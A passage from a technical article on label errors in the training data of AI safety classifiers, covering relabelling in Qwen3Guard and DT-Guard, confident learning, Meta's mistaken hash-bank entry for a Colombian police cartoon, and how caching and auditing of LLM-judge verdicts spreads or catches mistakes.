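Aegis 2.0 also handles ambiguity differently from BARRED. Annotators could label a doubtful sample "Needs Caution" instead of having to choose between safe and unsafe. The sample stays in the dataset, and a developer can later decide whether the classifier should block or allow such content.

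### When a unanimous jury trained a worse classifier

A jury can also do worse than a single model. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a small classifier called LEG, which decides whether a prompt is unsafe and marks the words that make it so. Existing datasets labelled prompts but not individual words, so the researchers had to generate the word labels.

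Their method relies on language models' tendency to accept a question's premise. They asked GPT-4o-mini why a prompt was considered safe and, separately, why it was considered unsafe. One question always contradicted the prompt's known label. If the model gave the known label both times, they kept the words it listed in both answers. If it accepted the false premise, they kept no word labels for that prompt.

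For comparison, three smaller open models also marked unsafe words, and a word counted as unsafe only if all three had marked it. The table shows the F1 of classifiers trained on each set of labels, measured against the words a human expert marked as unsafe.

| Test set | Small LEG: jury | Small LEG: opposed questions | Large LEG: jury | Large LEG: opposed questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 66.1 |
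| WildGuardMix | 38.7 | 60.7 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| ToxicChat | 24.8 | 36.1 | 26.7 | 50.4 |

The jury's labels did worse in all six comparisons, but the jury was at a disadvantage. Its members had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and may have been weaker than GPT-4o-mini. With the opposed questions, answers could also be checked against each prompt's known label, and Islam and Surdeanu do not describe giving the jury similar help. One expert marked only 50 prompts from each test set, and GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed moderately with the expert's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55. Most of the differences were about where a phrase begins and ends, such as "kill" versus "kill someone".

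The jury's voting rule probably explains part of the result. BARRED removes an example or sends it back for rewriting when its judges disagree, whereas the LEG jury labelled a disputed word "safe". If each of three models marks a truly unsafe word 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three mark it only 34% of the time, and the other 66% become false negatives in the training data. Requiring unanimity makes "unsafe" labels more reliable but "safe" labels less so, and therefore suits a filter that discards disputed items much better than a labeller that must label every word.

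Islam and Surdeanu avoided both outcomes when GPT-4o-mini failed their own check, which happened for 14% to 34% of prompts, depending on the dataset. They left out only the word labels for those prompts and kept the original safe or unsafe labels, so the classifier could still learn its main task from them. In a separate test on the small version of LEG, using only a fifth of the word labels lowered F1 on marking words by 1 to 6 points. But they dropped the other labels at random, so the test doesn't show what happens when a filter removes mainly the hard ones.

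## Relabelling of merged datasets in Qwen3Guard and DT-Guard

BARRED's generator and judges all worked from one rule. Developers of general-purpose safety classifiers usually start with several rules, because they pool public datasets whose creators defined unsafe content differently. A label can therefore be correct under its own dataset's rule but wrong under the rule the new classifier should follow.

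One dataset might label a request for an insulting limerick about the user's landlord unsafe because it could lead to an abusive reply, while another labels it safe because it does no serious harm. If the merged data has 300 such requests from the first dataset and 100 from the second, a classifier will probably learn to flag them. Nobody chose that rule, which follows only from the sizes of the datasets. If the stricter dataset also contains tidy prompts written by annotators and the other contains hasty messages from real users, the classifier may learn to be stricter with tidy prompts.

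Label sources disagree in other fields too. Brodley and Friedl's 1999 paper on mislabelled data drew one of its datasets from three existing maps of the world's vegetation, which agreed on only about 20% of the land surface.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged parts of nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. They found that mapping the old labels directly onto their own categories introduced mismatches and noise, so they relabelled everything. Three models from different companies agreed on 20,133 of the 32,460 examples, and people decided the other 12,327, or 38%. The 38% is not the share of wrong source labels, since the models could also disagree about which of 15 categories applied.

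### The same classifier on different benchmarks

Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of guard models, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Its main version labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. The same classifier can be used in a strict setting, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or a loose setting, which counts it as safe. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on four sets of prompts, from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

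| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |

Switching from strict to loose raises the score by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in its own run of the same model, with the score rising from 63.8 to 81.3 on ToxicChat and falling from 86.2 to 82.4 on Aegis 2.0.

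Part of the Aegis gap may come from how the doubtful texts marked "Needs Caution" are counted. NVIDIA trained one Aegis classifier that treated these texts as safe and two that treated them as unsafe. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) says that evaluations always count them as unsafe. If the Qwen team did the same, its strict setting suits Aegis partly because both count doubtful texts as unsafe.

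The scores are strong evidence of conflicting rules, but not proof, because the benchmarks contain different texts. The prompts that Qwen3Guard labels as controversial might be milder in ToxicChat. Mo and colleagues' results show that the texts matter too. They fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B on seven of their relabelled datasets and held out ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. F1 was 91 on unseen examples from the seven datasets and 37 on the two held-out ones, although all nine now used the same categories. Unfamiliar text, and probably a smaller share of harmful examples, must account for much of the difference.

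The labels conflict mostly on prompts. On English replies, the two settings of the 8-billion-parameter model differ by at most 6.3 points. The Qwen team suggests that some dataset creators label borderline prompts as safe because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others prefer to label them unsafe so that they are blocked before the chatbot replies.

### How the Qwen team labelled its data

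The team published its method in October 2025. The training set has more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic.

1. Models write prompts for each category. Some come in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. A pair this far apart teaches the classifier that "make" is harmless, but not where the boundary lies.
2. Several versions of Qwen vote on the label of each unlabelled example. On a small set labelled by people, the voted labels scored an F1 above 0.9.
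3. A translation model turns the originals into 15 more languages. The team checks the results with automatic tests, a judge and a manual sample.
4. The team splits the data into two halves, A and B, and trains a strict and a loose classifier on A. Both then label B. Where they agree, the example gets their shared label, and where they conflict, it becomes "controversial". The halves then swap roles.
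5. The team splits the data again and trains models on one half to correct the labels of the other. Qwen3-32B, a larger model than any in the Qwen3Guard family, acts as the teacher here.
6. The final classifiers train on the corrected data.

A large dataset can still contain many wrong labels at an F1 of 0.9. If half the examples are unsafe and precision and recall are both 0.9, one label in ten is wrong, or 100,000 in a million. The team also used the small human-labelled set as a reference when it combined the votes, so the score may be somewhat too high. All the votes came from Qwen models, whose errors are probably correlated.

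### Changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples

The strict and loose classifiers differ only in the proportions of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. If a classifier trained on a balanced set gives a text probability p of being unsafe, the odds are p/(1 − p). Doubling the number of safe training examples roughly halves those odds, and doubling the number of unsafe examples roughly doubles them. For example, a text with p = 0.6 has odds of 1.5. With twice as many safe examples, the odds fall to about 0.75, a probability of 0.43, and the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. In the Qwen team's preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive.

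If one classifier is trained with the safe examples doubled and the other with the unsafe examples doubled, they disagree when p is between one third and two thirds. "Controversial" therefore covers a range of uncertainty around the boundary between safe and unsafe. A kind of text can fall in this range because the source datasets disagree about it, because scattered errors have made its labels unreliable, or because the classifier does not understand it.

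The technical report says the strict classifier was trained on extra safe examples and the loose one on extra unsafe examples, but the team's own experiment implies the reverse. Most likely someone swapped the two descriptions when writing the report. This would not have affected the labels, because an example is labelled controversial whenever the two classifiers disagree, whichever is stricter. The team also chose the training mixes based on how the classifiers behaved on validation data, so it should have noticed if the mixes themselves had been swapped.

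But the text does not give the ratios, and it does not rule out that some other difference in training made the strict model strict. Anyone who copies the method should check which classifier flags more.

### Predicting a label without training on it

Splitting the data matters because a large classifier can memorise wrong labels. Its agreement with a label it was trained on is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

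Brodley and Friedl took the same precaution with their filter. They split a dataset into parts, trained classifiers on all but one part, predicted the labels of the part left out, and repeated this until every example had a prediction. In the vegetation data, they deliberately corrupted 14% of the labels. The accuracy of one simple classifier fell from 87.3% to 76.5%, and filtering by majority vote raised it to 85.0%. But the filter also discarded 20% of the correct labels and kept 18% of the corrupted ones.

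Those losses can fall heavily on rare cases. Another of their datasets graded the severity of bush fires by day. Before they added any errors, the majority filter kept only about 49 of the 972 training days with a fire (5%), compared with 84% of the days without one. Fires were uncommon and their severity was hard to predict, so genuine examples looked like labelling errors. A rare kind of harm could disappear from a safety dataset in the same way.

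Confident learning is a more careful version of the idea. Classifiers are often more confident about one class than another, so a single cut-off of 0.5 can produce too many suspects in one class and too few in the other. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, give each class j its own threshold:

t(j) = the average predicted probability of j among examples labelled j.

They then fill in a count matrix, where

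C(i, j) = the number of examples labelled i whose predicted probability of j is at least t(j).

An example that passes several thresholds counts only for the class with the highest probability. All the probabilities come from models that did not train on the example.

Here is an invented case with ten prompts, five for each label.

| Given label | Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Threshold passed |
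|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | 0.10 | Safe |
| Safe | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | Safe |
| Safe | 0.55 | Neither |
| Safe | 0.65 | Unsafe |

The five prompts labelled unsafe have an average "unsafe" probability of 0.60, which becomes the threshold for that class. The five labelled safe have an average "safe" probability of 0.75. The prompt at 0.55 passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would have treated it as an error. The count matrix is:

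| | Probably unsafe | Probably safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled unsafe | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled safe | 1 | 3 |

The two prompts off the diagonal are suspected label errors. To estimate the overall noise, the method scales each row to the number of examples with that label. The second row includes only four of the five prompts with its label, so its 1 and 3 become 1.25 and 3.75. The estimated noise rate is (1 + 1.25)/10, or 22.5%.

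Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds the errors exactly. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every safe text is equally likely to be mislabelled. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) notes that most early work made this assumption, and that interest has since moved to errors that depend on the content. Merged safety data violates the assumption badly, because an insulting limerick is much more likely to be mislabelled than a request for a cake recipe.

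The method can also mistake overlap between categories for labelling errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were mislabelled as "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is that ImageNet has both categories. A person can see this at once, which is a good reason to have people review the flagged examples instead of deleting them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to select examples for such review.

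### Errors in both halves

A random split puts the same recurring mistake into both halves. In the earlier example, some of the 1,000 harmless questions from people defending computer systems are wrongly labelled unsafe. Suppose the strict mix doubles the unsafe examples, the loose mix doubles the safe ones, and the classifiers recognise this kind of question and learn how often it has each label. Their predictions then depend on how common the mistake is.

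| Wrong labels among 1,000 | Strict classifier | Loose classifier | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 100 | Safe | Safe | 100 errors corrected |
| 500 | Unsafe | Safe | All 1,000 become controversial |
| 800 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 200 correct labels overwritten |
| 1,000 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Nothing changes |

When 800 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, relabelling makes the data worse, because the 200 correct labels look like the mistakes. When all 1,000 are wrong, every held-out prediction agrees with its label. Confident learning also finds no errors, because every example it counts falls on the diagonal, where the given and estimated labels match.

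Brodley and Friedl warned that if one mechanism labelled all the data, high accuracy on held-out examples may only mean that the classifier has learned the mechanism's errors. A vote among Qwen models determined the labels for much of Qwen3Guard's data. The teacher that later corrected those labels came from the same family, so it is unlikely to have corrected mistakes that the whole family makes.

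Translation can hide even isolated errors. More than half of the training data is in languages other than Chinese and English, and much of that portion is presumably translated. If a mislabelled English prompt is in one half and its French version is in the other, the classifier that checks the French version has already trained on the same mistake. Keeping all versions of a prompt in the same half would prevent this, but the technical report describes the halves only as disjoint.

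Developers could also split the pool by source, for example by training a model on Aegis and using it to label ToxicChat. A mistake that occurs in only one dataset would then show up as a disagreement. But every difference between the datasets' rules would too, and people would have to separate those differences from the mistakes.

### How much the relabelling helped

The Qwen team compared versions of its 4-billion-parameter model trained with and without the controversial label. The table shows each version's average F1 across seven sets of English prompts.

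| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---:|
| Two labels | 85.8 |
| Three labels, always strict | 85.6 |
| Three labels, always loose | 85.1 |
| Three labels, better setting for each benchmark | 89.4 |

The third label raised the average only when the team could choose the setting separately for each benchmark. The technical report's average of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model also depends on that choice. With either setting fixed, the model averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing classifier that the team tested without any such adjustment.

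A company that has labelled examples of its own traffic can legitimately choose a setting. But it can also move the threshold of an ordinary two-label classifier, so a fair comparison would have required tuning every model for each benchmark.

The teacher's corrections brought smaller gains. In the strict setting, average F1 rose by 0.47 points on prompts and 0.50 on replies. In the loose setting, it rose by 1.10 and 0.76. The strict gain on prompts comes entirely from ToxicChat, which improved by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six benchmarks cancel out. The team attributes the gains to the removal of noisy annotations. This is plausible, especially since the loose setting improved on all seven prompt benchmarks, but two training runs on identical data can also differ by half a point. A human check of a sample of the changed labels would be better evidence.

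### Keeping the original label as a second opinion

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from Ant Group that starts from an even larger pool of 1,918,565 examples. These came from existing safety resources and covered jailbreaks, toxicity, bias and several other areas. The researchers relabelled the pool with the language model GLM-5.1 and checked each new label against the original.

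1. GLM-5.1 reads the example and writes out its reasoning. It then labels the user's intent, the category of risk and the safety level, which can be safe, unsafe or borderline.
2. If the new safety label matches the original, the example stays in the set.
3. If they differ, GLM-5.1 labels the example three more times.
4. If the three new answers unanimously support a change, an expert reviews it. The example stays with its new label if the expert confirms the change, and leaves the dataset if the expert rejects it.
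5. If the three answers are split, the example becomes "Borderline".

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---:|
| Raw pool | 1,918,565 |
| Left after relabelling and filtering | 1,121,574 |
| Left after balancing | 811,897 |
| Borderline examples in the final set | 44,763 |

Relabelling and filtering removed 796,991 examples, or 42% of the pool, and balancing removed another 309,677. The published totals don't show how many labels were changed and how many changes experts rejected. Other filters, such as the removal of duplicates, probably account for most of the 796,991. The procedure as described removes an example only when an expert rejects a change to its label, so experts would have had to read every removed example. Ding and colleagues' annotators handled about 90 examples an hour with a model's help. At that speed, the work would take nearly 8,900 hours, not counting the changes that experts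 approved.

Borderline examples make up 5.5% of the final set because the researchers aimed for about 5% when they balanced it, so this share doesn't measure how much of the data is ambiguous.

Using the original labels gives DT-Guard an advantage over a random split. If GLM-5.1 mislabels a whole class of texts, the human labels in a source dataset can differ from its labels every time, and an expert reviews the disagreements. This works less well where another language model wrote the original labels, since nobody reviews a mistake that both models make. The three extra votes add little independent evidence because they come from the same model.

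Discarding the changes that experts reject also wastes information. In each of these cases, GLM-5.1 gave a different label from the original four times in a row, and an expert judged its correction wrong. Because there are only two main labels, the original was probably right. Training on these examples with their original labels could help the new classifier avoid GLM-5.1's systematic errors. Restoring those labels would take almost no extra work, because the expert has already read the text.

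### A third label or a forced decision

Developers who find a disputed example can ask a person to decide, drop it, or give it a third label. Mo and colleagues chose people, which gives every example a definite answer but is expensive for a pool of two million. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for text and images, drops disputed examples. A model maps each label to the new categories and then checks it, and examples that might switch between safe and unsafe go into a pool of hard cases. Several models label that pool repeatedly, and the developers keep only the examples with consistent answers. As with BARRED, this probably removes many of the texts that show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

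A third label makes it possible to keep those texts and mark the disagreement between datasets. Its main benefit is that companies with different rules can share a classifier. Qwen advertises the controversial label as a way for users to adjust strictness on demand. Qwen3Guard also labels the category of harm, so a company could block controversial texts about self-harm and allow those about politics.

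The classifier's developers left open whether controversial texts should pass, so whoever deploys it has to decide, and may do so without noticing. *qwen3 guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a software library that runs the model, explains that these texts pass only if the deployer turns off the strict option. A company with rules as permissive as ToxicChat's could block many acceptable prompts because it never looked at that option.

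Choosing a setting deliberately is also hard, because "controversial" does not always mean that policies differ. The clearest evidence comes from RTP-LX, a benchmark of harmful prompts in many languages. In Spanish, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 falls from 88.9 in the strict setting to 77.4 in the loose one. In Arabic it falls from 88.4 to 43.5, and across 30 less common languages the average falls from 83.9 to 43.9. The strict scores are similar, so the model detects the harm in Arabic too, but it seems to label much more of it controversial. Annotators' standards may vary between languages, but the size of the gap suggests that the model is less confident in languages with less training data. A company that tested the loose setting only in Spanish would let through far more harmful text in Arabic than it expected.

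Errors in the third label are also difficult to measure. Qwen defines "controversial" by disagreement between applications, so an auditor would need to know which applications count. DT-Guard's "Borderline" label partly records whether GLM-5.1 changed its answer, which may have little to do with the text being labelled.

Ding and colleagues propose a risk score from 0 to 100. A company can flag everything above 20, 40 or 60, or choose its own threshold using a small set of labelled examples. The training scores are still uncertain, because a language model wrote them and its judgments matched people's on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies.

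The researchers then rescaled the scores to fit the source datasets' original labels, using 0 to 40 for texts labelled safe and 40 to 100 for texts labelled unsafe. This raised agreement with people by about two points, but it can bring back the conflict between datasets. For example, a score of 50 becomes 20 if the source labelled the text safe and 70 if the source labelled it unsafe.

This classifier and Qwen3Guard's loose setting both averaged an F1 of 84.0 on five public sets of prompts. On Ding and colleagues' own benchmark, the classifier averaged 81.8, against 75.1 for Qwen3Guard with adjusted thresholds. The classifier had an advantage there because its training data used the same severity scale as the benchmark.

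A developer whose written rules settle a case should apply them, since a third label such as "controversial" would only preserve the inconsistencies of the source datasets. The third label makes more sense for models like Qwen3Guard, whose developers cannot know every customer's policy, but even they should reserve it for texts on which reasonable policies differ. To measure how often it is used that way, developers could ask people to review a few hundred "controversial" examples and say whether the written policy already settles them.

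## A wrong stored verdict in Meta's matching bank

When a labelling system stores and reuses its verdicts, one mistake can mislabel thousands of items. The best-documented public case involves Facebook posts rather than training data.

In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, showed three officers beating someone on the ground, and carried text that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022. By then it had three views and no user reports.

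This account comes from *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have judged. Its software converts each image into a hash, a string of data, and compares it with the hashes in the banks. A match can lead to removal, a warning screen or no action, and Meta can use a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Two reviewers have to agree before an image enters that bank, so a second reviewer presumably made the same mistake.

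When the user appealed, Meta kept the comment down but cited its policy on inciting violence instead of its policy on dangerous organisations. It later concluded that both decisions were wrong.

Meta also removed other users' copies of the image. These users and the Colombian user filed 215 appeals, and 210 (98%) succeeded. The total number of copies removed is not public because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it. The decision also omits when the cartoon was added to the bank. The removals and successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around January 2022, but the entry was still active when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta cleared it, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts only after that.

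### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked items that draw many successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrong entries, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It accepted the recommendation on rechecking only in part, because separate teams run the banks and no single fix would suit them all. For some banks, staff already pulled items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals. When reviewers clear an image, they also move it to an "ignore" bank, which marks it as harmless and prevents further removals.

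A circuit breaker that paused an entry after five successful appeals in a row would probably have caught the cartoon within the first few appeals, because 98% of the appeals over it succeeded. The rule would rarely pause a correct entry. If users won 10% of appeals against correct entries, the probability of five wins in a row would be 1 in 100,000.

Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture because a later step can correct an earlier error. The cartoon case weakens that argument, because appeals restored 210 individual posts but left the entry in the bank and did nothing for users who had not appealed.

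A bank can also lack an entry it should have. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a sexual deepfake of an Indian public figure that Meta did not bank until the Board asked about it. Meta had banked a similar image of an American public figure because of news coverage, but the Indian case had received none.

Nobody files an appeal over a mislabelled training example, so a developer who stores verdicts has to look for the wrong ones deliberately.

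### What the lookup key must contain

Developers store verdicts partly to save money. If 10,000 training items contain only 4,000 distinct texts, storing verdicts avoids 6,000 calls to the judge. Developers also want repeatable results, so that a change in the final classifier comes from the step they altered and not from the judge answering differently. *Caching*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, gives both reasons for storing model outputs.

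The lookup key is the set of details that must match before the system reuses an answer. Inspect's key consists of the model's name and web address, the full prompt, the settings, the available tools and the run number. The Go Authors (2024) wrote code that stores verdicts on whether a text breaks a policy. Its key combines the checker's name with a hash of the policies, the text and any prompt that produced it. This kind of hash changes completely if a single character changes, so only exact copies match.

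For a labelling pipeline, the key needs six parts.

| Part of the key | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The text and any context that the rule depends on | A reply keeps its "harmless" label after a prompt that makes it harmful |
| The category definition | Old verdicts survive a change of rule |
| The judge's exact model version | One dataset mixes the verdicts of two judges |
| The judge's prompt | Verdicts given under different instructions look comparable |
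| Settings, such as temperature and tools | A quick trial run supplies the final labels |
| The number of the run | A repeated judgement returns the first answer |

Context is the hardest part to get right for images. The cartoon was acceptable everywhere, yet matching on the picture's hash alone still led to errors. For an armed group's logo, whether a post is propaganda or news may depend on the caption, which the hash does not include.

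The Go code hashes the text followed by the prompt, with no separator between them, so a reply "ab" to the prompt "c" has the same key as a reply "a" to the prompt "bc". This will rarely cause trouble in practice, but a separator would prevent it.

### When the definition or the judge changes

Refining a specification, as Cisco did, changes the correct label for some texts but not their stored verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how many verdicts might change. They had language models judge whether recorded agents had behaved safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. They also reran identical prompts and tried rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent. All runs used temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's answers.

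| Judge | Identical rerun | Equivalent rewording, beyond reruns | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The percentages are the shares of verdicts that changed. Switching to the lenient policy changed between a third and two thirds of all verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so ordinary data would probably change less. Even so, a dataset that kept its old verdicts after such a switch would be badly outdated.

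The rewordings are harder to handle when designing a key. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing them, flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its usual variation. The judge's own instructions also affect the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one model's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's prompt.

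A key should therefore contain the definition's full text, or a hash of it, because a version number works only if somebody remembers to change it. But correcting a typo in the text then invalidates every stored verdict. A developer who cannot judge everything again can re-judge a random sample under the corrected text and keep the old verdicts if very few change.

Model names cause a similar problem, because many are aliases that point to whichever version is newest. UK AISI warns that if a key contains such an alias, lookups will keep returning the old version's answers after an update, and it recommends using names that include a date. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also used a "latest" alias for one judge and did not record which version answered, although a separate test on the same day recorded it.

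Adjacent versions of a model can judge differently. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to rank ten models by comparing their answers with a fixed reference. The two judges put about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Replacing the judge with another company's model is a bigger change. Two of the models Weng and colleagues tested agreed on only 63% of items, and the most similar pair agreed on 88%.

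### Near matches that differ in one word

Exact matching fails whenever someone adds a comma or crops a picture, so many systems accept near matches. For text, they usually convert each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and reuse a verdict when two embeddings are similar enough.

Sentences with similar wording can have opposite meanings. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so no similarity threshold could accept the harmless rewording and reject the negation.

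*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured how often a chatbot gives a stored answer meant for a similar but different question, for example by confusing "How do I pause my subscription" with "How do I cancel my subscription". With a loose similarity threshold, 11% to 34% of all requests got the wrong stored answer. A human check found mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, so the true rates are lower.

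A mismatch is less likely to cause an error with stored verdicts than with stored answers, because there are only two verdicts and a mismatched text will often get the right one by chance. This is less likely near the boundary of a rule, especially with deliberately similar pairs like Ant Group's. "How do I block a phishing site?" and "How do I build a phishing site?" are useful as a pair only if each keeps its own label, and a near-match lookup could give both the label of whichever came first.

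A second model can check each near match before the system reuses the answer. Xin and Abouelseoud tried this with a small relevance model. Without further training, it allowed 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more reuse than a plain threshold at the same error rate on one benchmark, but did worse than the threshold on the other. After training on labelled near matches from each dataset, it beat the threshold at all 18 settings tested. On several years of customer-support messages, however, the share of correct matches drifted over time, and the same training made performance worse.

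Exact matching is the safer default for training labels, because a wrong match puts an error into the data, while a missed match only requires one extra call to the judge.

### One verdict behind 300 labels

Reusing a verdict only for an exact match still repeats the judge's errors. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache that limited its error rate, but it counted a reused answer as an error only if it disagreed with the model that had supplied the answers. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were incorrect, about the same share as when the model answered directly.

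Suppose a developer builds 10,000 training items from 4,000 distinct texts, some of which appear in several conversations. The judge's only mistake is on a text that occurs 300 times. One wrong verdict out of 4,000 is an error rate of 0.025%, but it makes 3% of the training labels wrong.

If people check 400 of the distinct texts at random, they have a 10% chance of including the one with the wrong verdict. If they instead check 400 of the 10,000 items at random, their sample will contain 12 copies of that text on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 4 in a million.

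Those 12 copies out of 400 give a fair estimate of how much of the corpus is wrong, which is 3%. But they all come from a single mistake by the judge, so counting them as 12 separate mistakes would wrongly suggest that the judge will mislabel 3% of the texts in the next dataset too.

The two rates answer different questions, so an audit should report both. Let rᵢ be the number of items that use verdict i, and let eᵢ be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The reuse-weighted error rate is

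Σ rᵢeᵢ / Σ rᵢ = 300 / 10,000 = 3%.

The plain error rate of the verdicts is Σ eᵢ / n, where n is the number of distinct verdicts, here 1/4,000.

A developer can estimate the reuse-weighted rate by sampling verdicts with probability proportional to rᵢ. Drawing items at random does this automatically. Reviewers need to read each distinct text only once, and the audit should list the distinct wrong verdicts next to the share of wrong items.

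Weighting each item in the same sample by 1/rᵢ gives the judge's plain error rate. In the example, the 12 copies have a total weight of 12/300, or 0.04. If the other texts occur about 2.4 times each, the other 388 items have a total weight of about 160. Dividing 0.04 by 160 gives 0.025%, which is the correct figure, but an estimate based on one mistake is very uncertain.

Checking every heavily reused verdict is often simpler. At most 200 verdicts can each account for 50 or more of the 10,000 items. Once people have checked all of those, any single remaining mistake affects less than 0.5% of the corpus. This works only if the copies are the same, which translations and paraphrases may not be.

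### Judging stored entries again

Between human audits, a developer can send a random share of stored entries back to the judge, bypassing the store, and compare the new verdicts with the old. Heavily reused entries should again be more likely to be selected. This check finds outdated verdicts and mistakes that the judge does not repeat. It cannot find mistakes that the judge makes every time, so a person or at least a different model has to look for those.

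Some disagreement between runs is normal even when nothing has changed. The safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested gave different verdicts on 0.7% to 6.8% of identical reruns. Ayyagari found rates from 0.13% to about 10% for judges that compared two answers, and noted that hidden caching by the cloud service could have lowered the measured rates. Claude Opus 4.8 was fairly consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. A single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time.

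Other judges changed their answers more often. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, while the overall score barely changed. That study compared two closely matched models, which produces many near ties, so a judge of clear rule violations should change its verdicts much less often. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models changed about 14% of their verdicts at a temperature of 1.0, which allows more randomness.

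A recheck therefore needs a baseline. If a developer re-judges 400 entries with a judge whose reruns differ 6.8% of the time, about 27 verdicts will change by chance. If 60 change after a model update, the extra 33 suggest that the update affects roughly 8% of the stored verdicts. Without the baseline, the developer would estimate 15%.

Storing verdicts concentrates these random slips on fewer texts, without changing the average number of wrong labels. If slips are equally likely on every text, a 6.8% difference between reruns corresponds to a 3.5% chance of a slip in each run. Judging a text afresh for each of its 300 uses would then produce about 10 wrong labels and 290 right ones, so the classifier would still learn the right label. With one stored verdict, there is a 3.5% chance that all 300 labels are wrong and the classifier learns the mistake.

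Judging such a text five times and storing the majority verdict takes little computation. If errors were independent, this would cut the chance of storing the wrong verdict from 3.5% to about 0.04%. Real errors cluster on borderline texts, so the gain would be smaller. Among items on which a judge ever changed its verdict, Ayyagari found that two runs disagreed roughly a third of the time. For these texts, it is better to store the split vote and send the text to a person.

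The five judgements must also come from five separate model calls. If the cache key omits the run number, the first run stores an answer and the other four reuse it, which looks like perfect agreement. Inspect includes the run number by default, but a user can turn that off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* bypassed the cache for a repeat test, in which a language model agreed with its earlier verdict on 71 of 82 pairs, whereas cached answers would have matched on all 82.

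People's judgements can depend just as much on earlier answers. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026), three Dutch police experts classified 2,031 images and videos for a list of child sexual abuse material. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.893 when reviewers could see earlier labels and 0.670 when they could not. Requiring two or three people to agree, as Meta does, therefore offers less protection if the later reviewers see the first answer.

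### An audit of every entry

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a list of hashes of child sexual abuse material, which technology companies use to find and remove copies. A false entry could spread to every company that uses the list. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), an image goes through three reviews before it joins the list. NCMEC then invited an outside company to check the list, and called this the first audit of its kind.

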